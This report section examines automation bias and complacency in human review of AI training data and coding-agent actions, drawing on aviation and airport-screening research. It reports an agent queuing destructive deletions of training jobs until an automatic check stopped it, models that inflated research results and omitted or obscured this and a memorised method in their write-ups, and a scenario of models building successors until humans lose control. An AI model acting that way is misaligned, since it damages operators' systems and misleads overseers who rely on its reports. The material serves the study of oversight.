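| People recover slowly when they have to take over | They have only seconds or minutes | Seldom for data, sometimes for agents on live systems | Fails for data (inference) |
| The last chance to object comes just before the machine acts | Nobody can undo the action | Only after release | Transfers in changed form (inference) |
| People who have experienced failures check more | They find out about the failures | Seldom, unless someone plants errors | Fails (inference) |
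| A miss reveals a faulty check | The item has a known right answer | For facts, but not for interpretations | Transfers in changed form (partly tested) |
| Busy people stop checking a reliable machine | Neglect has no immediate consequences | Yes | Transfers (partly tested on agents' commands, not on data) |
| People miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare | Sound items far outnumber faulty ones | Yes, in a good dataset | Transfers (partly tested on labels) |
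| People struggle to check a machine that decides better than they do | The machine is more able | Increasingly | Transfers (partly tested) |
| Working in a team does not prevent automation bias | Members rely on one another | Only if reviewers know of each other's work | Transfers in changed form (inference) |
| Unused skills fade | People go a long time without practice | Depends on their other work | Transfers in changed form (inference) |

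### Time to act and time to undo

In Endsley and Kaber's game, boxes kept moving towards the centre while students worked out what was happening, but a dataset does not change while a reviewer investigates it. If she finds on Monday that a filter has deleted the wrong letters, the damage will be no worse on Thursday, and she can use the time to find out what the filter was for. She may be as disoriented as a pilot whose autopilot has just switched off, but the result is a delay of a few days rather than a crash. She is short of time only if the schedule is tight, for instance because the hospital has booked expensive computers for Tuesday morning.

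Adaptive automation, one remedy for slow recovery, is probably also less useful for reviewing datasets than for flying aircraft, because dataset review is slow work. It moves tasks between the person and the machine as conditions change, for example by handing control back to an operator at intervals. *Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025) combined 35 studies and found that adaptive automation improved safety-related measures, such as noticing critical events, by about 0.30 standard deviations. The effects tended to be strongest in fast, risky work such as aviation and the control of military drones. In simpler tasks, a well-designed fixed arrangement did almost as well.

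Some work in model development is fast, however. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an incident with Claude Code, a tool in which Anthropic's language model, Claude, works as an agent. During a long session inside Anthropic, Claude tried to shut down processes across roughly 2,000 pods (units of running software) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of graphics chips. An automatic check stopped it. A person who had to catch those commands by hand would have been in much the same position as the pilot.

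People can also undo most decisions about data if they keep the original records, but this gets expensive once a model has been trained on the data. Retraining one of Tice and colleagues' models would cost about $80,000. The computation grows roughly with the number of parameters times the amount of text, so retraining a model with ten times the parameters on 20 times the text would cost about $16 million. At that price, a developer who learns of a fault may well prefer to patch the finished model with a little more training, even if this only hides the fault.

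A pilot's decision often becomes irreversible within seconds, but a data reviewer's may remain reversible for months, until outsiders download the model's parameters and nobody can recall them. A company that runs the model only on its own servers can still withdraw it. Someone other than the reviewer usually decides whether to release the model.

### Faults that nobody reports back

Berlin participants who saw a decision aid fail during training checked it more carefully afterwards. Data reviewers get much less such feedback. Suppose a nurse approves 200 batches of labels a year, and four contain a serious fault. If the hospital traces only one of those faults back to its batch, she hears about one fault in 200 batches when the true rate is one in 50. If careful checking is worthwhile whenever more than one batch in 100 is faulty, she will wrongly conclude that it is a waste of time.

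She has reasoned correctly from her evidence, but she is still complacent by the field's definition because she checks less than the software's actual reliability warrants. Automation can hide faults in aircraft too, as when an autopilot compensated for a failing engine, but that fault became obvious before the flight ended.

A known right answer also matters, because without one nobody can count what a reviewer missed. Questions about a company's emissions have a right answer, but questions about the theme of a conversation often don't, so for themes researchers could measure only how far a suggestion swayed people. Complacency research can still be useful for such labels if it measures that influence instead of misses.

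Research questions have right answers, but finding them can take a lot of work. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by the research group Epoch AI in which two models each had 3,000 hours of chip time to invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both reported inflated results because they had repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced better scores, much as the healthcare workers with the diabetes model could keep the best of several tries.

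The transcripts show that both models had recognised this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's write-up left out its own repeats. A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, scored higher by partly rebuilding the human method, which it had apparently memorised. It did not mention where the idea came from.

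The write-ups contained little that was directly untrue, so a supervisor could have verified every sentence and still been misled. The researchers had to check the results themselves. A pilot has an altimeter, which measures air pressure and doesn't depend on what the autopilot reports, but a supervisor who relies on an agent's account of its own work gets her main information from the system she is supervising. The experiment covered only one research problem, so it can't show how often write-ups mislead in general.

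### Approving what an agent wants to do

The attention findings have the best evidence. People in the 1993 flight simulation missed failures when they had other tasks, and people who work with agents usually have other tasks too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's researchers use coding agents throughout the day, often several at once. Each request for permission interrupts other work, and approving it without reading it has no consequence until something breaks.

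Anthropic found that users of Claude Code approve 97 per cent of its requests to run a command or take a similar step. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93 per cent and said that people stop paying close attention over time. But approval rates alone do not show complacency. If three requests in 100 are unwanted, a perfectly careful user approves 97 per cent, and so does someone who rejects three at random. Users also reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude proposes. They may read plans more closely, or plans may be wrong more often.

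Testing whether approval tracks quality requires knowing which requests are bad. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and replaced one request in each person's session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) rejected it. An automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent).

| Who stopped the command | Commands |
| --- | --- |
| Both the tester and the classifier | 137 |
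| Only the classifier | 800 |
| Only the tester | 6 |
| Neither | 110 |

Requiring approval from both would have blocked 943 commands, so the testers would have raised the share blocked from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

Testers caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. This resembles the complacency that developed in the flight simulation. But people who click quickly get through more requests, so the testers who reached 50 requests may have been less careful from the start.

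The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, with none of their own files at risk. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Real users might protect their own work better. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to make the classifier the default.

Evidence from real work is weaker. Among sessions flagged by Anthropic's safety system, serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the classifier. Users had chosen their own mode, and a model graded the harm. In an earlier test on 52 dangerous actions from real sessions, the classifier missed 17 per cent. Anthropic acknowledged that for people who check every action carefully, switching to the classifier is "arguably a regression".

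According to Anthropic, users start a quarter of interactive sessions with permission checks turned off. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, an earlier study by Anthropic researchers, found that new users approve everything automatically in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, and do so more often as they gain experience. The increase could reflect complacency or justified trust, and the figures don't show which.

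None of these people were reviewing training data. The closest comparison is the emissions experiment, in which people caught 82 per cent of simple slips in suggested figures, but checking was their only task and more than half of the scored suggestions were wrong. The testers faced one dangerous command among many harmless ones while trying to write software. Someone who approves labels for a mostly accurate dataset between other duties is more like the testers, so her catch rate could be much closer to 14 per cent than to 82. This is an inference, because nobody has run the experiment with labels.

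### Supervisors who know less than the machine

AI companies now ask people to check research by a machine that may make better decisions than they do, an arrangement Bainbridge found strange in factories. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gave figures for how much of this research AI does and how people oversee it. Using ratings from its own models, the company estimated that Claude had led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

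"Led" means people give general instructions and supervise while Claude does most of the work, as Yang Chen explained for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. None of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous. About 30,000 agents were working at the same time, and they can hand tasks to other agents. Wheatley (2026) says in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that one agent may delegate dozens.

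According to Yang, the agents made more than a billion decisions in August. Reading them all at ten seconds each would take nearly 1,400 people a year. An automatic monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 over the month. This rate does not measure how often the agents were wrong.

Human supervision therefore has to consist mostly of setting goals and judging results. OpenAI says that people set the research priorities, choose which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found a similar division in about 400,000 coding sessions: people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. This arrangement resembles batch processing, a level of automation that left students slow to recover from failures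 in Endsley and Kaber's game.

Outsiders know little about how well this supervision works. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, had unusually good access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR added that much of this evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

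The machine's judgement is improving too. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports a test that compared Claude's choice of the next research step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real projects. Claude's choice held up against the researcher's 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. If a model were right in 64 of every 100 disagreements, a supervisor who always overruled it would lose 64 good steps to prevent 36 bad ones. To improve the results, she would need to identify the 36 bad steps, which is hard for someone whose judgement is usually worse than the model's.

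Checking can still be easier than doing. Epoch's researchers discovered the repeated runs by examining what the models had done, without inventing a better method themselves. Machines can also do some of the checking. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark in which a model must use a published paper's code and data to reproduce the results. Models succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had nearly solved the benchmark 15 months later. According to a second-hand account in TokenFeed's *Claude now writes 90% of Anthropic's code*, an automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the problems that human reviewers of the company's code had missed.

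### Many reviewers, and what they forget

A cockpit has room for two pilots, while hundreds of people may review a dataset. The extra reviewers could catch many more errors. If two people each catch 60 per cent of the errors and work independently, together they catch 84 per cent.

But people tend to make less effort when they know someone else is doing the same job, which psychologists call social loafing. If each reviewer relied on the other and caught only 35 per cent, together they would catch 58 per cent, slightly fewer than one diligent person alone. Large projects also divide the work by stage, so the labelling team and the filtering team may each assume that the other has dealt with strange records. Reviewers can avoid social loafing by working separately, which is much harder for two pilots in the same cockpit.

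There is little evidence of skill loss, even in the settings where the idea began. None of the 35 studies that Johnson combined measured whether people kept their skills over the long term. Only two had people do the task by hand afterwards. One of these found no difference in manual skill, and the other found a slight decline.

Whether a data reviewer loses her skill probably depends on what else she does. A nurse who spends one afternoon a week approving labels still sees patients on other days, so she will still recognise an urgent case. An engineer who used to read raw records and now reads only summaries has no such practice. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and conducted 53 interviews about how AI was changing their work, and found both hope and concern. Such opinions can't show whether anyone's skills have declined. A before-and-after test would be easy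 to arrange, since labelling a hundred old letters by hand puts nobody at risk.

### When a correction becomes part of the machine

A pilot who wrongly switches off the autopilot leaves it unchanged for the next flight. Manufacturers do change autopilots after incidents, but engineers design and test each change. A data reviewer's mistake can become a rule in the model without an engineer designing it, because the model trains on her labels. Training for the model's successor may then begin with that model's suggestions.

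Suppose again that a share e of the suggested labels is wrong, and that reviewers accept a share u of the wrong ones and reject a share o of the right ones. With two possible labels, and a new model that makes errors at the same rate as its training labels, the next round begins with

e′ = u·e + o·(1 − e)

Suppose reviewers accept 40 per cent of the wrong labels (u) and reject 10 per cent of the right ones (o). If the first model gets 2 per cent of its labels wrong, the error rate would rise to 10.6, 13.2 and then 14.0 per cent over three rounds. If it gets 30 per cent wrong, the rate would fall to 19.0, 15.7 and then 14.7 per cent. Both approach o / (1 − u + o), or 14.3 per cent, which is also the break-even point for a single review. After a few rounds, the error rate depends almost entirely on the reviewers' habits rather than on the first model.

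Real models don't copy errors so evenly, because they learn consistent mistakes as rules. When letters are wrongly marked urgent for mentioning "no chest pain", the next model learns whichever label most of these letters carry. Reviewers who correct 60 per cent of them have therefore probably solved the problem, while those who correct only 31 per cent will probably face the same mistake on all such letters in the next round.

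In a cockpit, catching 31 per cent of the faults would prevent roughly 31 per cent of the harm. Catching the same share in training data may prevent almost none of the harm, while catching 60 per cent may prevent nearly all of it. A small loss of attention can therefore greatly increase the harm when reviewers are catching about half the faults, but make little difference at other catch rates.

The loop can also affect the reviewers. After a few rounds, the software's suggestions match their judgments more often, partly because it has learned their mistakes. They find less to correct and have more reason to trust it, although its accuracy may be no better. This too is an inference, because the two large label-review experiments each covered a single round, so no participant saw suggestions from a model that had learned from their own corrections.

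Anthropic has warned of a similar process on a larger scale. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports the company's scenario, in which models build their own successors and occasional misalignment becomes more common and harder to understand over the generations, until people can no longer control the models. Nobody has measured such a process. The arithmetic for labels suggests that the number of faults could fall as well as rise, depending on how many each round of checking removes.

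### Supervising something that does not exist yet

An operator's situation awareness concerns a system that is already running. When a reviewer examines training data, the model may not exist yet, so she may have no behaviour to observe. Labelling the records by hand would probably teach her more about them than approving suggested labels. But the experiments with insecure code showed that even experts who know the data can fail to predict how a model will behave. The finding that active work helps people understand a system may therefore apply to the dataset but not to the model.

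Her mistakes also spread further. If a driver misses one hazard, the harm usually ends with that journey. Suppose 50 hospitals use the finished model, each sorts 100,000 letters a year, and a fault affects one letter in 1,000. One oversight by the reviewer then leads to 5,000 wrong decisions a year. A check is worthwhile when p × L > c, so she should check for much rarer faults than a driver would, because L is much larger. She will not learn this from experience, since she notices the effort each check takes but sees none of the wrong decisions.

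A data reviewer's closest counterparts in aviation are the people who design aircraft and the inspectors who certify them. The cockpit and plant experiments studied neither group, so their results may be a poor guide to how such people become complacent.

Developers can test whether a set of corrections helps by training a small model with and without it, comparing the two and discarding both. This lets them rely less on anyone's vigilance than pilots, who can't repeat a flight to see whether an intervention helped. However, the comparison works only if someone thinks to test the behaviour that has gone wrong.

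### Does machine learning have the same control problem?

In 2019 the philosopher John Zerilli and three colleagues applied the cockpit research to machine learning, in particular to people who use software to make decisions, such as judges who see a risk score. They defined the control problem as the tendency of people to become complacent, over-reliant or too diffident when they work with a reliable machine. They took four causes from Bainbridge: people can't follow the machine's reasoning, can't stay attentive when little happens, assume the machine is infallible, and lose their skills. They focused on the assumption of infallibility, and saw no reason to expect learned models to cause less complacency than older automation.

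Zerilli and colleagues argue that people stay alert when a machine is plainly poor but stop checking one that is nearly always right, and that neither training nor expertise prevents this. Once a machine is nearly perfect, which they equate with being better than a human expert, it no longer matters much whether anybody checks. They therefore see three options for high-stakes decisions. People can use a plainly imperfect tool while still doing the whole job themselves, hand over only the parts at which a machine is nearly perfect, or wait for a better machine. Zerilli and colleagues prefer the second option, and would effectively bar people from interfering with the machine's part.

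Their example is New Zealand's accident compensation scheme, which receives about two million claims a year and accepts around 96 per cent of them. Its planned software would accept simple claims by itself but could not decline any, and all other claims would go to staff. A software error could therefore cost the scheme money but could not deprive an injured person of help.

The experiments with agents support the central part of this argument, since people who had seen dozens of harmless requests approved a dangerous one. But the experiments also show that a system can be better than people without being nearly perfect, whereas Zerilli and colleagues treat the two as the same. Anthropic's classifier was far better than the testers and still missed 11 per cent of the dangerous commands. A person who merely approves requests adds very little to such a classifier, yet its remaining errors could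 still do serious harm. Anthropic continues to recommend human review for high-stakes changes.

The claim that poor machines keep people alert applies to training data only if reviewers notice that the machine is poor. In the emissions experiment, participants accepted about a third of the wrong suggestions, and seeing three wrong ones at the start made no clear difference. Nobody told participants which answers had been wrong, and data reviewers seldom find out either.

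Dividing the labeling between software and people is also harder when both sets of labels train the same model. Suppose the hospital copied New Zealand and let software mark letters as urgent but never as routine, leaving the rest to nurses. In a working clinic this would be fairly safe, because a wrong "urgent" takes only a few minutes of a doctor's time. In a training set, the same label teaches the model to send similar letters to the front of the queue, and if there are enough of those letters, urgent patients will wait behind them. The nurses could label their share perfectly and still get a bad model, so they can't safely ignore the software's labels.

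## How can data control be arranged so that people can still intervene?

People probably have the best chance of intervening when software picks out doubtful records, reviewers judge them before seeing a suggested label, and a trial run shows whether the corrections changed the model. Nobody seems to have tested all three together. The best evidence for any single part comes from airports, where security staff search X-ray images for weapons that software has added as a test. Support for the other arrangements comes from small experiments or from reasoning based on how people and models behave.

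### Judging before seeing a suggestion

One way to prevent anchoring is to hide the software's suggested label until the reviewer has recorded her own. She then sees the suggestion and looks again if the two labels differ. The European Union paper on human oversight reports that some radiology departments encourage doctors to work this way with AI, and that delaying the AI's suggestion can reduce automation bias. It suggests the method for tasks that aren't urgent, which include most work on training data.

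When the hospital's nurse judges a letter independently, she loses the time that the software's suggestion was supposed to save, since she could approve about ten labels in the same time. The method therefore suits samples and difficult cases. It can also fail at the second step, when she sees the software's label and may abandon a right answer because the two differ. If the hospital records her answers before and after this step, it can count how often this happens.

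In independent double labelling, two people label the same records without seeing each other's answers, and a third settles any differences. This at least doubles the cost, but it also allows an estimate of how many errors both people missed. Suppose two nurses check the same 10,000 labels. The first finds 60 errors and the second finds 50, of which 30 are the same. The second nurse found half of the first nurse's errors, so she probably catches about half of all errors, which makes the total about 100:

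N ≈ n₁ · n₂ / m = 60 · 50 / 30 = 100

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of errors each nurse found, and m is the number they both found. Together they found 80 different errors, so about 20 remain. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way. The estimate assumes that the nurses miss errors independently. If some errors are hard for anyone to spot, both nurses will find the same easy ones and the estimate will be too low.

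### Showing two conflicting suggestions

*Double Triangle Annotation* (Yi, 2026) uses disagreement between models to decide which records people review. Two models from different companies label every record, and the software accepts their answer if they agree. Otherwise, a person sees both answers next to the original record and decides. A second pair of models and a second person repeat the process, and a final reviewer settles any differences between the two results.

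Yi tried this on a page from an 1887 directory of French doctors, with about 380 fields such as names and addresses. The first two reviewers corrected 70 and 100 fields, and the final reviewer corrected another 16. The finished text had a word error rate of 0.3 per cent. One reviewer had accidentally left an entire entry blank, which the second system could reveal. On a larger set of 13,595 fields, the models agreed on more than 85 per cent, so people had to examine fewer than 15 per cent.

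Yi argues that the method also reduces anchoring, because the person sees two competing answers instead of a single one to accept. This is plausible, but the test measured accuracy rather than anchoring and had no comparison group that saw only one answer. The final reviewer was also one of the first two reviewers, so the final check was less independent than the design intends.

The method depends on the models rarely making the same mistake. If their errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is the product of their error rates. Yi uses rates of 8.7 and 4.4 per cent, which gives 0.4 per cent. But both models may misread the same smudged print. Suppose 5 per cent of the fields are badly printed, and the models get 60 and 50 per cent of those wrong. If their overall error rates stay the same and their other errors are independent, both models are wrong on 1.6 per cent of fields,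 about four times as many.

When two models both misread an address in transcription, they will often misread it differently, and the disagreement reveals the error. The hospital's letters have only two possible labels, so two models that are both wrong always agree. Yi recommends that people also check a random sample of the records on which the models agree, and the hospital would need this check even more than a transcription project would.

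### Mixing manual and automatic work

After their experiment with the diabetes model, Bhattacharya and colleagues proposed letting people combine manual and automatic steering, which the system they had tested did not allow. In a combined system, software could list suspicious values, such as an insulin level of zero, and a nurse could decide whether to correct them, drop the variable or leave the data alone. This would take her less time than searching for the faults herself and give her more choice than only approving ready-made corrections.

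The group's earlier EXMOS experiment offered both screens, but it had no comparison group with only one screen, so it can't show that the combination works better. A hybrid could also lead people to treat the software's list as complete. A program that looks for missing values won't flag a plausible but wrong label, so reviewers also need some time to check records it hasn't flagged.

Reviewers can also alternate between checking the software's suggestions and labeling by hand. Every Monday, the hospital could switch off the suggestions while each nurse labels 100 random letters, which would take 50 minutes. A computer simulation and Bainbridge's advice to plant operators support this, but neither involved training data. Nobody knows whether labeling by hand on Monday would keep a nurse alert on Thursday. Even if it didn't, her labels would give the hospital a fresh estimate of the software's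 error rate, unless a manager picked easy letters to save time.

### Planting known errors

Many airports add stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs to the images of passengers' bags. A screener presses a button when she suspects a threat, and the software immediately shows whether it was planted. Real bombs are extremely rare, so the planted images give her more practice at spotting threats. They also show her employer how often she misses one.

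*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.2 million planted threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Roughly 3 per cent of bags contained one. It compared the screeners' scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who found more of the planted threats also did better in the covert tests, and a score one standard deviation higher was associated with almost 50 per cent higher odds of passing.

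However, the planted threats were easier to find than the real ones. Screeners found 79 per cent of the items in the covert tests and a larger share of the planted threats. In an earlier study that Buser and colleagues cite, screeners thought about a third of such images looked unrealistic. A planted-error score is therefore better for comparing reviewers or tracking them over time than for estimating how many real faults they catch.

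A score based on only a few planted errors is mostly luck. Buser and colleagues measured its reliability, meaning the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. About 100 planted threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough to compare groups. A reliability of 0.8, the recommended minimum for decisions about individuals, took between 159 and 324. A standard formula predicted the improvement well:

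r₂ = k · r₁ / (1 + (k − 1) · r₁)

Here r₁ is the test's current reliability and k is how many times longer the test becomes. If 100 planted threats give a reliability of 0.7, then 200 give 1.4/1.7, or about 0.82.

The number needed rose over the four years because more screeners were finding nearly all the planted threats, which made good and very good screeners hard to tell apart. The screeners may have become more skilled or just recognised the images. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace more of the easy images when the average catch rate approaches 90 per cent.

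To use the method on training data, someone changes a few labels known to be right, records the changes and reverses them before training. The planted errors have to resemble the faults that matter. People in the emissions experiment caught far more simple slips than broken rules, so a company that planted only slips would greatly overestimate how well its reviewers catch errors. Feedback can also create false confidence. Buser and colleagues note that screeners may assume a bag is safe once the software has told them it contains no planted threat.

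CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, describes a study in which airport screeners' catch rate began to fall after ten minutes when their workload was high. Screeners at the airport that Buser and colleagues studied usually changed position after about 20 minutes. Label reviewers may need similarly short sessions, though reading letters is a different task and reviewers can usually pause whenever they like.

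### Undoing, approving and testing changes

A version history preserves the original records and logs every change, with the name of the person who made it and the reason. It should also show which version of the data trained which model. Programmers have managed their code in a similar way for decades. A hospital would need little storage for this. If each letter takes up three kilobytes, 100,000 letters need 300 megabytes, and a thousand complete copies would fit on an ordinary hard disk.

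A version history lets people roll the dataset back to an earlier state when they discover a fault. But a rollback does not change a model that has already trained on the faulty version, or the labels that the model has since suggested for other datasets. Somebody still has to find those labels and pay to retrain the model.

Peer approval requires a second person to agree before a change takes effect. The European Union paper recommends this sequential check for decisions that leave time for deliberation, but it offers arguments rather than measurements. Peer approval is most useful for changes that affect many records, such as a filter or a new labelling instruction. Requiring it for every corrected label would double the work and encourage people to approve without looking. The second person may also trust the first, so the hospital could ask her to open 20 of the affected letters and write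 down what the change does before she sees her colleague's reasons.

Developers can test directly whether an intervention changes the model by doing trial training runs with and without the disputed batch. They have to keep everything else the same and compare the resulting models on freshly labelled records. Data attribution is meant to estimate the same effect without retraining, but it is less reliable.

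Suppose the hospital tests both models on 400 new letters from a clinic whose old labels look suspicious. The models give different answers on 40 letters. The model trained without the clinic's old labels is correct on 30 of these, and the other model is correct on ten. If the labels made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about twice in 1,000 tests. Training also involves random choices, such as the order of the letters, so the developers should repeat both training runs several times before concluding that the labels caused the difference.

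The hospital's small model might train in minutes. Training a large model costs much more, so its developers can run the trial on a smaller one, but the problem may not appear there. For example, training on insecure code made GPT-4o broadly misaligned but had little of this effect on weaker models.

### How many records must an audit cover?

If a share p of the records has a fault, a randomly chosen record is sound with probability 1 − p, and n of them are all sound with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one fault, that probability must be no more than 5 per cent:

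(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

When p is small, n is roughly 3/p. If the reviewer recognises only a share d of the faults she sees, p becomes p · d. The last column below shows the result when d is 31 per cent, as it was for the broken rules in the emissions experiment.

| Records with the fault | Sample if she recognises every fault | Sample if she recognises 31% |
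| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 96 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 965 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 9,660 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 96,600 |

At 30 seconds a letter, 299 letters take two and a half hours and 30,000 take 250 hours. An audit can therefore find common faults quickly but needs a very long time to find rare ones.

The calculation assumes that every record is equally likely to be selected. Opening the first 299 letters in a file does not meet this assumption, and those letters may all come from one clinic. The calculation also assumes that the dataset is much larger than the sample. If exactly ten of the hospital's 100,000 letters are faulty and nobody reads a letter twice, reading about 25,900 is enough, rather than 30,000.

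The most important assumption is that the reviewer recognises the fault when she sees it. If she never does (d = 0), no sample is large enough to reveal it. For example, someone could read every number list that carried a preference for wolves and find nothing wrong. Planting errors can help estimate d, but only for the kinds of fault that somebody knows how to plant.

Reviewers can find concentrated faults with less work by sampling each group separately. A reviewer who reads 20 random letters from a clinic of any size has a 95 per cent chance of seeing a recognisable fault that affects at least 14 per cent of its letters. The European Union paper similarly recommends samples that represent different groups, with more checks where the risk is high or the software is uncertain. It warns that sampling often finds harmful decisions only after they have taken effect. Auditing the data before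 training can avoid this problem.

### Measuring whether people really intervene

Organisations often report how frequently people override a machine, because the software records this automatically. The European Union paper describes an audit of Viogén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police officers followed the system's recommendations in 95 per cent of cases. Like the approval rates for coding agents, that figure can't show whether anyone was complacent.

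With e for the share of wrong suggestions, u for undercorrection and o for overcorrection, as in the review formula, the override rate is

e(1 − u) + (1 − e)o

Suppose 50 of 1,000 suggested labels are wrong. One nurse rejects 45 of the wrong labels and five correct ones. Another rejects 50 labels at random, including perhaps two or three of the wrong ones. Both have an override rate of 5 per cent, but the first leaves ten wrong labels, counting the correct ones she rejected, and the second leaves about 95. A target for overrides would make this worse, since reviewers could meet it by rejecting correct labels. The first nurse's rate would also fall if the software improved, even if she worked just as carefully.

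Several other measures are more informative:

| Measure | How to obtain it | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Catch rate for planted errors | Plant wrong labels and count the rejections | The planted errors may be easier than real ones |
| Undercorrection | Have someone relabel a sample without suggestions, then count the wrong labels that reviewers accepted | Both people may misunderstand the same rule |
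| Overcorrection | Include labels that experts have verified and count the rejections | The verified cases may be unusually clear |
| Time per item | Record how long each decision takes | A slow reviewer may still lack the knowledge she needs |
| Change in the model | Train with and without the corrections and compare the results on fresh labels | The test may leave out the behaviour that changed |

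A nurse who catches 80 of 100 planted errors has a true catch rate of between about 71 and 87 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Someone who rejected every label would catch all the planted errors, so the hospital also needs labels verified as correct to count false alarms. The airport data had the same gap, because Buser and colleagues had no usable count of false alarms.

Time per item is most useful for identifying reviews that were too fast to be careful, such as three seconds on a 120-word letter. A normal reading time proves little, because people in the emissions experiment spent as long judging wrong suggestions as right ones. Managers can also cause careless reviews. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which matched welfare claims against tax records, many employees processed debt notices without proper review. The European Union paper attributes this partly to targets that put the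 number of notices ahead of their accuracy.

None of these measures shows what reviewers will do when a correction is unwelcome. The same paper describes experiments with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, who followed unfair recommendations as readily as fair ones and tended to put their company's interests first. A nurse might catch every planted error but stay silent about a real fault if fixing it would delay the launch. The hospital could record which reported faults led to a change, and how long each change took.

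### How to spend 200 hours on 100,000 labels

Suppose four nurses and a doctor have a combined 200 hours to review 100,000 letters that software has labelled urgent or routine. They have time to approve every label but not to read every letter properly. If each reading takes 30 seconds, as the plan below assumes, reading 24,000 letters would take all 200 hours. The plan is original to this report.

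| Work | Hours |
| --- | --- |
| Label 3,000 random letters before seeing the suggestions | 25 |
| Have a second nurse independently label 1,200 of these | 10 |
| Label 20 letters from each of 60 clinics | 10 |
| Judge 6,000 letters on which two models disagree | 50 |
| Prepare and read 100 planted errors and 100 verified right labels | 20 |
| Look for patterns in the errors, rewrite instructions and relabel | 50 |
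| Check and approve changes that affect many letters | 5 |
| Compare models trained with and without disputed labels | 15 |
| Audit 1,800 new random letters | 15 |

The random letters come first because they show how common errors are. The second reading shows where the nurses disagree with each other, and the hospital can also use those 1,200 letters as a test set if it keeps them out of training. The letters from each clinic are meant to catch faults that a random sample could easily miss.

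Nurses spend 50 hours on the letters on which the models disagree, because these contain the most errors per hour of reading. Suppose each of two models mislabels 5,000 letters, and 2,000 of these are the same letters. The models then disagree on 6,000 letters, and the first model has mislabelled 3,000 of them. If the nurses recognise every error, they will correct those 3,000 labels in 50 hours, or 60 an hour, compared with six an hour if they read letters at random.

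For the other 2,000 errors, both models gave the same wrong label. About 60 should turn up among the 3,000 random letters. If 45 of those 60 mention "no chest pain", the doctor can write a clearer instruction and have the software relabel every letter that contains the phrase. This would correct about 1,500 errors in letters that nobody has read and leave about 500 errors in the whole dataset. If the team had spent all 200 hours reading random letters, it would have corrected about 1,200 errors and left 3,800.

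These figures are optimistic because they assume that the nurses recognise every error and that the new instruction creates none. The planted errors test the first assumption. A nurse records her own answer before she sees the planted label, so the hospital can tell whether she didn't know the right answer or gave it up when the software disagreed. Each nurse sees all 100 planted errors, which make up about 3 per cent of her letters, as at the airport. The doctor prepares the errors because the nurses would recognise any they had planted themselves.

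The final audit tests both assumptions. If 500 errors remain, the 1,800 new letters should contain about nine. Finding nine would suggest a true error rate between about 0.2 and 1 per cent. If the nurses find 40 instead, something has gone wrong, and the team can use the version history to undo the relabelling.

The trial runs come before the final audit and may change the plan. If removing one clinic's labels clearly improves the model on that clinic's new letters, the team should relabel that clinic's training letters before doing anything else. If the planted errors show that nurses miss most cases of a rare disease, the hours should go to a specialist, because more reading by the same nurses won't help much. The plan has no separate time for periodic manual work because the nurses can spread their reading of the random letters over several weeks.

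### What EU law requires

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, deals with human oversight and training data in separate articles. Both articles apply to high-risk systems, including some used in education, asylum and criminal justice.

The European Commission's *Article 14* concerns oversight of finished systems. Its current wording requires providers to design systems that people can oversee effectively "during the period in which they are in use". The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article defines as a possible tendency to rely automatically or too much on a system's output. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before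 anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) believe that the Act's provision on automation bias is the first in EU law to name a cognitive bias, but they doubt that it will achieve much. The provider must make people aware of the bias, yet the bias occurs in the organisation that uses the system and depends partly on how that organisation arranges the work. It is also hard to prove that someone relied too much on a machine when nobody knows the right answer. Psychological evidence adds to the doubt, since Parasuraman and Manzey found that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias.

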